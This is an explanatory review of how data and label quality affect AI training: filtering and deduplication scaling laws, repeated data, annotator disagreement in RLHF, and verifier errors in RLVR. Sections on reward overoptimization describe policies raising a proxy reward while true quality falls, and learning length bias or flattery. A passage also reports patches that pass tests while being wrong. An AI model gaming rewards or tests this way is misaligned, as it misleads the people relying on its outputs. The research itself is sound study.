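The final model had 7 billion parameters and was trained on 2.6 trillion tokens, including some added code and mathematics. It scored 64% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. Meta's Llama 3 8B, trained with 6.6 times as much compute, scored 66%. The two models' average scores across all 53 tasks were also close.

The figure of 6.6 is not the multiplier for better text. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens, almost 1,900 per parameter, far past the point where extra tokens lower the loss efficiently. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, the differences in size and tokens between the two models lower the loss by only about 0.037. With parameters and tokens in balance, about 2.5 times the compute would give the same improvement. The models also had different recipes.

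DataComp-LM includes a smaller but cleaner comparison. Li and colleagues trained the standard 7-billion-parameter model on their own dataset and on FineWeb-Edu, a strong competitor that is also heavily filtered. The model scored 44.1 with 140 billion tokens of their text and 41.9 with 280 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. The model trained on their text also did slightly better on MMLU and on the full set of tasks. Their text was therefore worth at least twice the compute in this comparison. Removing the test questions they could find in the training text did not lower MMLU scores, so leaked answers probably do not explain the gain.

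### Cleaning can change the slope

A single compute multiplier describes a dataset well only if the multiplier stays the same as compute grows. Suppose the loss is E + k/C^g, where C is compute and E, k and g are constants. If better text lowers only k, the multiplier is the same at every scale. If it also changes g, the multiplier rises or falls as compute grows, and the dataset that gives the lower loss in small runs can give the higher loss in large ones.

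Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026) found both kinds of change in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*. They made 23 versions of Common Crawl, called QualityPajama, by filtering it, removing duplicates, or having a language model rewrite it. They then trained over 2,000 models with 100 million to 8 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens, and fitted a separate scaling law to each version. Stricter cleaning did not steadily improve the constants. The exponent for model size rose after they removed offensive pages, fell after they removed garbled text, and rose again after they removed duplicates.

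Two of their fits show how a ranking can reverse. For a model so large that only the amount of text limits it, the loss from limited data is 1537/D^0.23 for text that passed only the first filter and 210/D^0.16 for text that passed three more, where D is the number of tokens. The more heavily filtered text gives the lower loss with 10 billion tokens, but the curves cross at a few trillion, more than ten times as much text as any of the models had seen.

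At the compute used to train the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the projected best number of tokens per parameter differed by a factor of up to 182 between versions of the text. A team that cleans its data but keeps its old ratio of tokens to parameters could lose much of the benefit.

The largest claimed saving came from removing duplicates. Ardalani and colleagues estimate that deleting exact copies, which left 83% of the text, was worth 100 times the training compute. When near-copies were deleted too, training needed about a tenth of the compute it needed after exact deduplication alone. These two savings should multiply to about 1,000 times, but they report a total of about 300.

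The exact figures are doubtful for other reasons too. In these fits g is about 0.12, so a multiplier of 100 corresponds to cutting the loss above the floor by about 42%, and the multiplier depends on where the floor is. The fitted floor for the deduplicated text is 0.05, which would require an ideal model to give the correct next token a typical probability of 95%. No model of ordinary prose could do that. Also, over a limited range, a large coefficient with a steep exponent gives nearly the same curve as a small coefficient with a shallow one. Some of the differences between datasets may therefore be accidents of fitting, although deduplication quite plausibly saves more compute than its effect on volume would suggest.

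Li and colleagues found much steadier rankings. Across ten ways of choosing text, scores at 1.4 billion parameters correlated at 0.96 with scores at 6.9 billion. But their design makes steady rankings likely, because the pool of raw text is about 57 times as large as the number of training tokens at every scale. A filter that keeps 2% of the pool always leaves slightly more text than the training run uses, so strict filtering doesn't create a growing shortage of text as scale increases. Developers who have already collected most of the public web cannot enlarge their pool in step with their compute.

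### What happens when the best text runs out

In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) trained models to match pictures with text, increasing the amount of training while keeping the pool fixed at 128 million image-caption pairs. A standard filter kept the roughly 10% of pairs whose captions best fitted the images. When training used 128 million samples, counting repeats, the filter raised average accuracy on 18 tasks by 7.5 percentage points. Beyond about 450 million samples, models trained on the unfiltered pool did better.

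By that point the model had seen each filtered pair about 35 times and each unfiltered pair three or four times. Goyal and colleagues model error as falling with a power of the number of samples, and assume that the exponent shrinks each time a sample repeats, halving after a fixed number of repeats. A good pair starts out more useful than a mediocre one, but after enough repeats it becomes less useful than a mediocre pair the model has hardly seen. The best filter therefore becomes looser as compute grows. Keeping the top 10% to 20% of pairs worked best in their shortest runs, but looser filters did better in their longest runs.

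Language models can train on the same text a few times with little harm to performance. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2025) found that the returns diminish after about four passes. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) found that repeating a high-quality collection can beat using a larger, loosely filtered one when compute is limited.

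The usual scaling law cannot describe this trade-off, because D stands both for how much text exists and for how much the model reads. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, separate the two. They write D for the number of different examples and T for the total number seen, including repeats, and replace the two shrinking terms of the old law with a quantity

h = a/N^α + b/T^β + cN^γ/D^δ

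The loss is then E + (L0 − E) × h/(1 + h), where L0 is the loss of a model that has learned nothing. The first term of h represents a model that is too small, the second too little training, and the third overfitting, in which the model learns chance features of its training examples. Longer training reduces only the second term. Enlarging the model reduces the first but increases the third, so for any fixed dataset there is a size beyond which a larger model does worse. On 60,000 handwritten digits, that size was around 250,000 parameters.

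How soon a team reaches this limit depends on its training recipe. Kim, Kotha and colleagues, in *Pre-training under Infinite Compute*, also found that training on a fixed amount of text led to overfitting as they added passes or parameters. They then tuned weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small, and found that the best value was 30 times the usual one. With it, the loss fell steadily as the models grew. When larger models do worse, they may therefore need stronger regularization, such as more weight decay, which is much cheaper than obtaining new text.

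### Training on the whole crawl

If the best filter loosens as compute grows, then with enough compute it may be best not to filter at all. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested this by comparing a random sample of Common Crawl, containing about 670 million tokens, with five filtered versions of it. The loosest filter kept half the text, RefinedWeb's rules kept 13%, and the DataComp-LM filter kept 2.1%. They trained models of increasing size for increasing lengths of time to find the lowest loss each version could reach, regardless of how much compute it took.

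A model with 15 million parameters did better with filtered text, and seemed likely to do so however long it trained. But for models with 330 million parameters or more, training on the raw text eventually gave better results than training on any of the five filtered versions. Mohri and colleagues tested the models on three cleaner collections, one of them educational, so the raw text's advantage was not simply due to similar junk in the test data. The strictest filter had left only about 14 million tokens, but the raw text still did better when they increased that version to 100 million.

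They then deliberately added two kinds of junk, random strings of letters and extra web pages with the words shuffled. Both hurt the smallest model, but larger models did almost as well with random strings as without them, and often did better with shuffled pages. Given enough training, a 330-million-parameter model that saw two shuffled tokens for every normal one could outperform a model trained only on the normal text. With eight shuffled tokens for every normal one, the model had not caught up by the end of training, though its loss was still falling.

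Shuffled pages still carry some information, since "France" and "Paris" still tend to appear on the same page. A large enough model can also learn to tell shuffled pages from normal ones and predict each kind differently. Its only lasting disadvantage was on the first few tokens of a document, where it could not tell whether the page was shuffled.

Raw text needs much more compute to overtake filtered text as the dataset grows. A billion-parameter model trained on raw text needed about one pass through a 670-million-token sample to outperform one trained on text filtered with RefinedWeb's rules, but about ten passes when the sample had 10 billion tokens. Mohri and colleagues extrapolate that with the full 240 trillion tokens, overtaking would take about 10^30 operations, roughly 2,000 times their estimate for current frontier pretraining. That is enough compute to train a model with about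 17 trillion parameters for 40 passes through the text, or one with 170 trillion for four. The extrapolation covers a 24,000-fold increase in text, so it is very uncertain when raw text will overtake filtered text, if it ever does. Until then, filtering still saves compute.

The earlier paper *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* found that aggressive filtering made a GPT-like model worse on many tasks. It suggested that this happened because a quality score is only a proxy, and selecting too hard for it harms the real objective.

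### Where data quality sets a ceiling

Offline reinforcement learning gives the opposite result. The model learns from a fixed record of actions and their rewards, and cannot try new actions. *Suboptimal Data Can Bottleneck Scaling* describes experiments that varied the quantity and quality of such records separately. Quality limited performance even with ample parameters, compute and data.

If a model only imitates recorded driving, and every driver in the record brakes too late, the model learns to brake too late. A million more hours of the same driving would only help it copy that mistake more accurately. A model that also uses the rewards can learn which of the recorded actions worked best, but it gets little evidence about actions that nobody took.

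Training data that records poor performance is not always harmful. *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (Park, 2024) found that mediocre data can help if it covers many situations, because models often fail in situations missing from their training data. *Learning from the Right Mistakes* reports that some methods can learn from low-performing data if the mixture is right.

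A plateau is also weak evidence that the data is bad. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) used datasets up to 1,000 times the usual size, but many methods still levelled off far below the best possible performance. They suspect the cause is a long horizon, meaning that a method must trace the consequences of an action over many steps. If so, the remedy is a better algorithm.

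### Irrelevant text, repeated text and wrong targets

These results are consistent if each kind of fault is considered separately. Irrelevant text takes up capacity and training time, so it hurts small models most, and a large model can learn to distinguish it from relevant text. A model learns less each time a text is repeated, so repetition becomes a problem when there is more compute than new text to train on. A wrong target trains the model to give a false answer to an input it should answer correctly, and extra capacity does not help it recognize the error.

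Mohri and colleagues expect that a model which reads "The capital of France is Copenhagen" often enough will learn the wrong capital. They also work out when a filter would help. Suppose a share p of the relevant training examples give the right answer, and the filter keeps wrong examples at r times the rate at which it keeps right ones. After filtering, the share of right answers is p/(p + (1 − p)r), so the loss on that question falls by

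−ln(p + (1 − p)r)

A perfect filter (r = 0) lowers the loss by only 0.05 if 95% of the examples are right, but by 0.69 if half are right. A filter that keeps wrong examples more often than right ones raises the loss, even if it removes a lot of ugly text.

For Common Crawl, p may usually be high. Mohri and colleagues had a language model check pages related to questions in four academic subjects, and supporting pages outnumbered contradicting ones by at least 12 to 1. But they chose subjects that are easy to search for because their keywords are rare, and those subjects probably attract less misinformation than health or politics.

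Text quality and label correctness are different properties. A filter like the one in DataComp-LM selects text that resembles clear explanations, without checking whether the explanations are true. It could discard a badly formatted page that names the right capital of France and keep a fluent page that names the wrong one. The twelvefold gain from newer text is good evidence that choosing pages well saves compute in small models, but it does not measure the gain from correcting wrong labels.

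## How far can a reward learned from imperfect human preferences be trusted?

A program can check whether code passes its tests, but not whether a summary is good or an answer is helpful. For tasks like these, developers ask people which of two responses they prefer and train a reward model to predict the choices. They then train a language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. This method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Errors can enter when people choose, when the reward model learns from their choices, and when the language model learns from the reward model.

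### From comparisons to a trained model

The reward model reads a prompt and a response and outputs a number. If responses A and B get rewards r(A) and r(B), the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952, gives the probability that a person prefers A:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If two responses have equal rewards, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has a 95% chance. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so the zero point is arbitrary. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the person's choice, so training raises the reward of the chosen response and lowers that of the other.

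Next, the language model, which researchers call the policy at this stage, writes responses and learns from their scores. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained it on

R = r − β log(p/p₀)

Here r is the reward model's score for a response, p is the probability that the policy now gives that response, and p₀ is the probability that the starting model gave it. The average of log(p/p₀) over the policy's own responses is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model. The penalty keeps the policy's responses varied and close to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are more reliable.

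The policy that maximizes R on average has p proportional to p₀e^(r/β), so a small β lets small differences in reward change the policy a lot. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses this relation to train a policy directly from the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sets out the algebra. A simpler method, best-of-n, leaves the policy unchanged, generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. Its divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.2 for n = 8 and 5.9 for n = 1,000.

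### Small models with feedback against large ones without

Stiennon and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts. Their supervised models learned to imitate summaries written by the posters, and their feedback models were then trained further on people's comparisons of summaries. People preferred the summaries from a feedback model with 1.3 billion parameters over the posters' own 61% of the time. For a supervised model ten times as large, the figure was 43%. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* gives the larger model's size as 12 billion parameters and describes the effect of feedback as very large compared with the effect of scaling up.

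The result is good evidence that the supervised models were trained toward the wrong target. Training by imitation penalizes an unexpected synonym as much as an equally unexpected falsehood, and a tenfold increase in model size did not fix that. Among the models trained on human feedback, the one with 6.7 billion parameters clearly beat the smaller one, so size still helped once the target was better.

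The advantage of feedback models over supervised models in Stiennon and colleagues' summarization experiments is weaker evidence about label quality. The feedback models learned from about 65,000 comparisons that took thousands of hours of paid work, while the supervised models learned only from summaries written by Reddit users. The researchers could not afford to collect an equivalent amount of high-quality written summaries for a supervised model, so the result does not separate the benefit of preferences from the benefit of buying better human data in any form. The feedback models also wrote longer summaries, which explained about a third of the gap at 6.7 billion parameters.

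*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to requests of all kinds. About 40 contractors wrote example responses and ranked between four and nine responses to each of a larger set of prompts. People preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to GPT-3 even when InstructGPT had 1.3 billion parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion. But GPT-3 had been trained only to continue text. When both models had 175 billion parameters, people preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of following instructions.

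Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 models on about a million examples from each of two public collections, FLAN and T0. People preferred InstructGPT to these models 78% and 79% of the time, although its contractors had written or ranked responses to only tens of thousands of prompts. The public examples were mostly tasks that are easy to score, such as classification, while customers mostly wanted open-ended writing. The smaller, more relevant dataset produced the better model, but the researchers did not vary how many of the labels were wrong.

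OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes a summarizer, trained with 60,000 human labels, that learned to copy whole sentences from the source because its labellers preferred them. The instructions had only asked labellers to ensure accuracy. For the 2020 project, Stiennon and colleagues trained their labellers, answered questions in a shared chat room, and dismissed the weakest labellers. They also used much larger models and changed the training method, so better labels cannot account for all of the improvement.

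### How often do annotators agree?

Even with this supervision, labellers agreed with each other on only 72% of the training comparisons, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. For InstructGPT, agreement was 72.6% among the contractors who produced the training data and 77.3% among a separate group. Two people guessing at random would agree 50% of the time.

If every annotator makes random errors at rate η, two of them agree with probability a = (1 − η)² + η². Agreement of 72% then implies that about 17% of choices are wrong. Since (1 − 2η)² = 2a − 1, each of these labels is worth about 0.44 of a clean one by the earlier rule of thumb.

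Stiennon and colleagues' data allow a rough check on whether labellers' errors are random. Taking the majority choice of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Random errors at these rates would have raised it to about 79%, so the errors appear mostly random. Any bias that labellers and researchers share would not show up in this comparison.

The same arithmetic supports the decision to collect only one label for most pairs. A majority vote of three labels on one pair would be wrong about 7.5% of the time, so it is worth 0.72 of a clean label, while single labels on three different pairs are together worth 1.3 clean labels. Discarding doubtful labels also does more harm than good if their errors are random. When Stiennon and colleagues removed low-confidence labels, the reward model became less accurate, and removing labellers with poor agreement did not help.

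Noisy choices also make a reward model look worse than it is. InstructGPT's reward models predicted 72.4% of choices by the contractors they had learned from, and 69.6% of choices by other contractors. If contractors err at random, at the rate their agreement with each other implies, even a perfect reward model would match only about 84% of their choices. Under the same assumption, a model that matches 72.4% is right about 83% of the time, roughly as often as a single contractor.

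Doubling the number of comparisons raised the accuracy of the summarizer's reward model by about 1.1 percentage points, while doubling the model's size raised it by 1.8. More compute can therefore improve a learned reward even when the labels stay the same.

Disagreement remains when an AI annotator replaces people. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) describes a test on 209 pairs of responses in which annotators could choose either response or call them equal. An AI annotator, mainly GPT-4, agreed with trained experts 64% of the time and with members of the public 44% of the time.

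### Carelessness or a difference of taste?

Some disagreements are not errors. In summarization, researchers agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed, which suggests that most disagreements may have come from missed details or unclear criteria, though some researchers may have given way to a colleague. For chatbots, taste probably matters more. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of responses, and found that people disagreed about the better response in 39% and 24% of pairs. The researchers read samples of these disagreements and linked most of them to format, level of detail, prompts with more than one reasonable reading, or similar factors. Length played a part in about 40% of the disagreements.

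That is suggestive, but a careless click on a pair with one long and one short response would look like a difference of taste. Asking the same person twice is a better test. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 pairs of chatbot responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response 68% of the time. They repeated their choice 74% of the time when they had first called one response much better, and 59% of the time when they had called it slightly better. With so few comparisons, the overall figure could be off by about 11 points in either direction. Still, people's tastes rarely change in three days, so much of the disagreement between annotators may come from choices that each of them would not repeat. To find out, researchers would need to measure how often annotators agree with each other and with their own earlier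 answers on the same pairs.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that some annotators' answers express no preference. One annotator rated the same chatbot reply to "Hello", a greeting and an offer of help, three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100. The researchers found 44 cases in which a person's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They attributed 57% of these to the person having no real opinion and 32% to an opinion formed on the spot.

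Ghafouri and colleagues also found that less consistent annotators were more lenient. When annotators scored the harmfulness of prompts out of 100, the less consistent half gave scores about 13 points lower on average. Removing the most inconsistent people reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. If careless people tend to call fewer things harmful, hiring more of them will not average the error away. But the link may partly result from how consistency is measured, because someone who scores every dangerous prompt near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, while haphazard scores average out nearer the middle. The researchers leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators would produce a better reward model.

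Differences in taste cause problems even when every label is sincere. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models favoured one response about as strongly when people disagreed as when they agreed. Developers often keep only the majority choice, which discards how divided people were, but training on every individual choice did not solve the problem.

Even a reward model that captured the split exactly would not preserve it in the policy. If 60% of people prefer A to B, the correct reward for A is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With β at 0.05, the value Stiennon and colleagues used, the policy that maximizes R multiplies the starting odds of A over B by e^(0.41/0.05), or about 3,300. Real training stops well short of that maximum, but it still pushes the policy towards almost always giving the majority's answer.

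### What wrong choices do to the reward

Randomly flipping recorded preferences shrinks the differences between learned rewards without changing which option ranks higher. Suppose 90% of people prefer A to B, which corresponds to a reward lead of 2.2 for A. If 20% of the recorded choices are flipped at random, A wins only 74% of the time and its learned lead falls to 1.05. At that flip rate, no learned lead can exceed 1.39, however clear the preference.

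Wang and colleagues correct this by accounting for flipped labels in the loss. Their loss is the negative logarithm of (1 − η)P + η(1 − P), where P is the Bradley-Terry probability of the recorded choice and η is the probability that a label is flipped. The reward model can then fit the flipped labels without shrinking the differences between its rewards. But η is hard to choose, because the comparisons alone don't distinguish errors from real disagreement. If A wins 80% of comparisons, everyone may prefer A while 20% of the records are wrong, or one person in five may really prefer B. Wang and colleagues assume that one response in each pair is certainly better, so their method treats a minority's real preference as label error.

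Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured how much wrong preferences harm the trained policy. They report that between 20% and 40% of preferences in typical datasets are wrong. In their experiments, they used a large reward model in place of human judgement and corrupted its choices before training smaller policies with DPO. They then counted how often each policy's response beat the starting model's. Below 30% noise, adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped slightly at 45% noise, and a stronger KL penalty did not generally restore the lost performance.

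They tried three kinds of noise, two of which made close comparisons more likely to be mislabelled, and found little difference between them. But none of the three favoured a particular kind of response. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compares flipping labels at random with flipping them by length, which wrongly favours shorter responses. It tested Dr.DPO, which *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) introduced to make DPO resistant to wrong preferences. When at least 20% of labels were flipped by length, Dr.DPO did worse than ordinary DPO, so a method that relies on errors being random can fail when they are systematic.

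Reward models can also add their own bias. When labellers made small edits that improved and shortened a summary, other people preferred the edited version 76% of the time, but Stiennon and colleagues' 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time. A policy trained on that reward model gets a higher reward for writing longer summaries than people want.

### When the reward rises and quality falls

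Stiennon and colleagues trained policies with progressively weaker KL penalties against an early version of their reward model and asked labellers to judge the summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. With further optimization, labellers liked the summaries less, although the reward model predicted the opposite, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. This is overoptimization, in which the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward falls.

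Tracing the whole curve with human judges would be very expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, instead used a fixed reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, to define the true reward. It chose between pairs of responses, and they trained smaller proxy reward models on those choices. They optimized policies against each proxy and used the gold model to score the results. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the true reward followed

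R = d(a − bd) for best-of-n

R = d(a − b ln d) for reinforcement learning

where a and b are fitted constants. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Reinforcement learning needs more divergence both to reach its peak and to decline from it.

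The gold model always labeled the response it had scored higher as better, so the proxies learned from perfectly consistent labels. Overoptimization still occurred, because a proxy trained on limited data cannot match the gold model on every response the policy might produce. So cleaning the labels can delay overoptimization but cannot prevent it.

In a simple case, purely random errors in the reward would not produce this decline. Suppose the proxy reward equals the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with variances v and w. Each extra point of proxy reward then adds v/(v + w) points of true reward on average, or half a point if the variances are equal. The expected true reward rises more slowly than the proxy but never falls. For it to fall, the errors must depend on the response, or extreme values of the noise must be more common than in a normal distribution.

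Reward models that were larger or trained on more data reached a higher peak. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than guessing. Using four times as many comparisons gave a clear improvement, but making four passes through the same comparisons did no better than making one.

Policy size mattered less. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest true reward at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and true reward. The larger policy performed better at the start and gained less from the reward model, but it did not overoptimize more. The comparison covered only two sizes, so it is limited evidence about much larger policies. The KL penalty did not improve the true reward available at a given divergence. It had an effect similar to stopping training early, although Gao, Schulman and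 Hilton warn that this may depend on their training settings.

### How much do more comparisons buy?

Gao, Schulman and Hilton found no clean formula for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

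The argument starts from a simple selection problem. If the true rewards of responses are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the best of n random responses is on average about σ√(2 ln n) above the mean. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, so they cannot support a choice among more than that. A policy that picks the best of n responses also has a KL divergence of roughly ln n, so a limit of K allows it to choose among about e^K. Whichever limit is lower determines the gain. More exactly, Aouad and colleagues prove that the gain cannot exceed

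σ√(2 min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the share of all responses that would be relevant to a given prompt. They also construct cases that reach this limit up to a constant factor.

The limit K should therefore grow with ln M, so ten times as many comparisons justify raising it by only about 2.3. A policy that moves past it risks the decline that Gao, Schulman and Hilton observed.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues had a reward model with 70 billion parameters judge pairs of responses. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these judgements, and measured the highest true reward each could reach on new prompts. For the smallest proxy with clean labels, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in gain, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The advantage of √(log M) over log M was clearer for the larger proxies.

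Under this formula, more data adds little. √(ln M) is 3.21 for 30,000 comparisons and 3.55 for 300,000, so ten times the labels increase the gain by about 11%. Another tenfold increase, to 3 million, would add about 9%. The fitted curves also include a constant, which would change these percentages. Whatever its value, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons gives only a third of the improvement between 600 and 300,000.

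Label noise lowers the curve but does not change its shape much. Aouad and colleagues repeated the tests on the two smaller proxies, drawing choices at random from the Bradley-Terry formula, which changed 33.6% of the labels. The √(log M) curve still explained 95% to 96% of the variation, although plain log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better. Aouad and colleagues plot the loss in gain from noisy labels but give no figure for it. It can be roughly estimated by assuming that the only effect of noise is to reduce the effective number of comparisons to M(1 − 2η)².

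| Labels flipped at random | What 300,000 comparisons are worth | Gain lost |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 192,000 | 2% |
| 20% | 108,000 | 4% |
| 30% | 48,000 | 8% |
| 40% | 12,000 | 14% |
| 45% | 3,000 | 20% |
| 49% | 120 | 38% |

Flipping 33.6% of the labels would remove about nine-tenths of the evidence but only 9% of the gain. The loss in the experiment may be smaller, because choices drawn from the Bradley-Terry formula are wrong mostly when two responses are nearly equal. The losses in the table grow faster as the flip rate approaches 50%, much as Gao, Alon and Metzler found for win rates.

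The experiments leave some doubt about how well the formula applies to real training. Aouad and colleagues increased M by adding prompts with 300 comparisons each, so their smallest dataset covered two prompts. A reward model might learn more from the same number of comparisons spread over more prompts. They also used no human labels and trained no policies. Instead, they selected or reweighted up to 8,192 responses from a fixed model. Best-of-8,192 has a KL divergence of about 8, while Stiennon and colleagues' final policies reached 14 and 18.

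The formula also measures gain using the reward that generated the labels. If annotators consistently prefer copied sentences, longer answers or flattery, that reward includes those preferences. A larger dataset then helps the policy satisfy the annotators, which raises the measured gain even where the designers would judge the responses worse.

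## Do errors in automatic checkers slow training or ruin it?

When a program can check an output directly, developers don't need a reward model. The program can compare the model's final answer to a mathematics problem with an answer key, or run the model's code on a set of tests. Such a program is called a verifier, and training that uses its results as rewards is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The method needs no human judgements, and *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) notes that many researchers have assumed it is hard to cheat. But an answer key can be wrong, a verifier may not recognize that 1/2 equals 0.5, and a set of tests can miss a bug.

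### What happens in one update

Most RLVR uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. The model writes several answers to the same problem, and the verifier gives each a reward, usually 1 if it accepts the answer and 0 if not. To calculate each answer's advantage, the training program subtracts the group's average reward from the answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The program then adjusts the model's parameters to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

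If two of eight answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

### Why random errors shrink the signal

Now suppose the verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers (false positives) and rejects 30% of correct ones (false negatives), whatever the answers look like. A correct answer earns 0.7 on average and a wrong one earns 0.1, so the gap between them is 0.6 instead of 1. In general, the gap is

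J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

This is Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one no better than chance. If a quarter of the answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.1, or 0.25. Correct answers then score 0.45 above the average, instead of 0.75 with a perfect verifier, and wrong answers score 0.15 below it, instead of 0.25. Both gaps shrink by the same factor, J = 0.6, so the update is still in the right direction. Dividing by the standard deviation rescales both gaps again, by a factor that depends on how often the verifier accepts answers. If both error rates equal η, J is 1 − 2η, which is also the factor by which random flips weaken the evidence in labels.

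Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what this does over a whole training run. Let w be the probability that the model answers a problem wrongly, and let s be the standard deviation of the rewards. In the simplest version of their model, with large groups and small updates, w changes at the rate

−k × (J/s) × w²(1 − w)²

where k depends on the learning rate. Everything except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is above zero, the model learns and w falls towards 0. If J is zero, w drifts with no consistent direction. If J is below zero, training favours wrong answers and accuracy collapses.

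On this account, random errors change how fast a model learns but not its final performance. With J at 0.6, training would take about 1/J, or 1.7, times as many steps. That estimate ignores chance variation in which answers the model writes and which ones the verifier misjudges. If this variation dominates, training would take closer to 1/J², or 2.8, times as many steps, as it does with flipped labels.

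Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, on about 10,000 Python problems. They flipped verdicts at random, ran each setting five times, and stopped after two passes through the problems. Before this training, the model solved 12.8% of the test problems.

| False positive rate | False negative rate | J | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
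| 0% | 0% | 1 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The direction changed at J = 0, as the theory predicts. But the runs were too short to show whether the noisy ones would have caught up, and Rad and colleagues leave that question open. Their theory also implies that noise permanently lowers accuracy when training includes a KL penalty, which pulls the model back towards its starting point. The model settles where the reward and the penalty balance, and a smaller J shifts that balance towards more errors.

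False positives did more harm than false negatives at the same J. This may be because, in the theory, the update depends on J/s as well as J. Most of the model's early answers were wrong, so a verifier that accepted 70% of wrong answers produced widely varying rewards, which made s larger and the updates smaller. By the same formula, false negatives do more harm late in training, when most answers are correct.

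### How often do real verifiers err?

Programs that match answers by fixed rules err mostly by rejecting correct answers (false negatives). In the studies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed, at least 99% of the mathematics answers that such checkers accepted were correct, but they accepted only 86% to 93% of correct answers on average. On general science questions, that share fell to between 35% and 58%. In one audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct, and the checkers had rejected them mostly because of language, formatting or notation. Results also depend on settings, as four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 54% and 95% of the same set of rewritten but mathematically identical answers.

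Test suites for code more often produce false positives, because a few tests rarely cover every case. On 28.5% of tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, an automated attacker found a repair that passed the tests but was known to be wrong.

Language models used as judges also tend to accept too many wrong answers. On MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, one such judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, for a J of 0.50. A rule-based checker on the same problems accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones, for a J of 0.90.

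A model that checks its own work can be a much worse verifier. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that one self-checking model caught only 9% to 13% of its wrong answers to olympiad problems, while public tests caught 82% to 91% of faulty programs. J cannot exceed the share of wrong answers that a verifier catches, so the self-checking model's J was at most 0.13.

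This pattern has exceptions. One reward model for mathematics accepted only 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39% of correct ones. When language models wrote tests for code repairs, 62% of the tests rejected the correct repair. Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a verifier tends to accept wrong answers or reject correct ones depends more on what it checks and who built it than on whether it is a rule, a test suite or a model.

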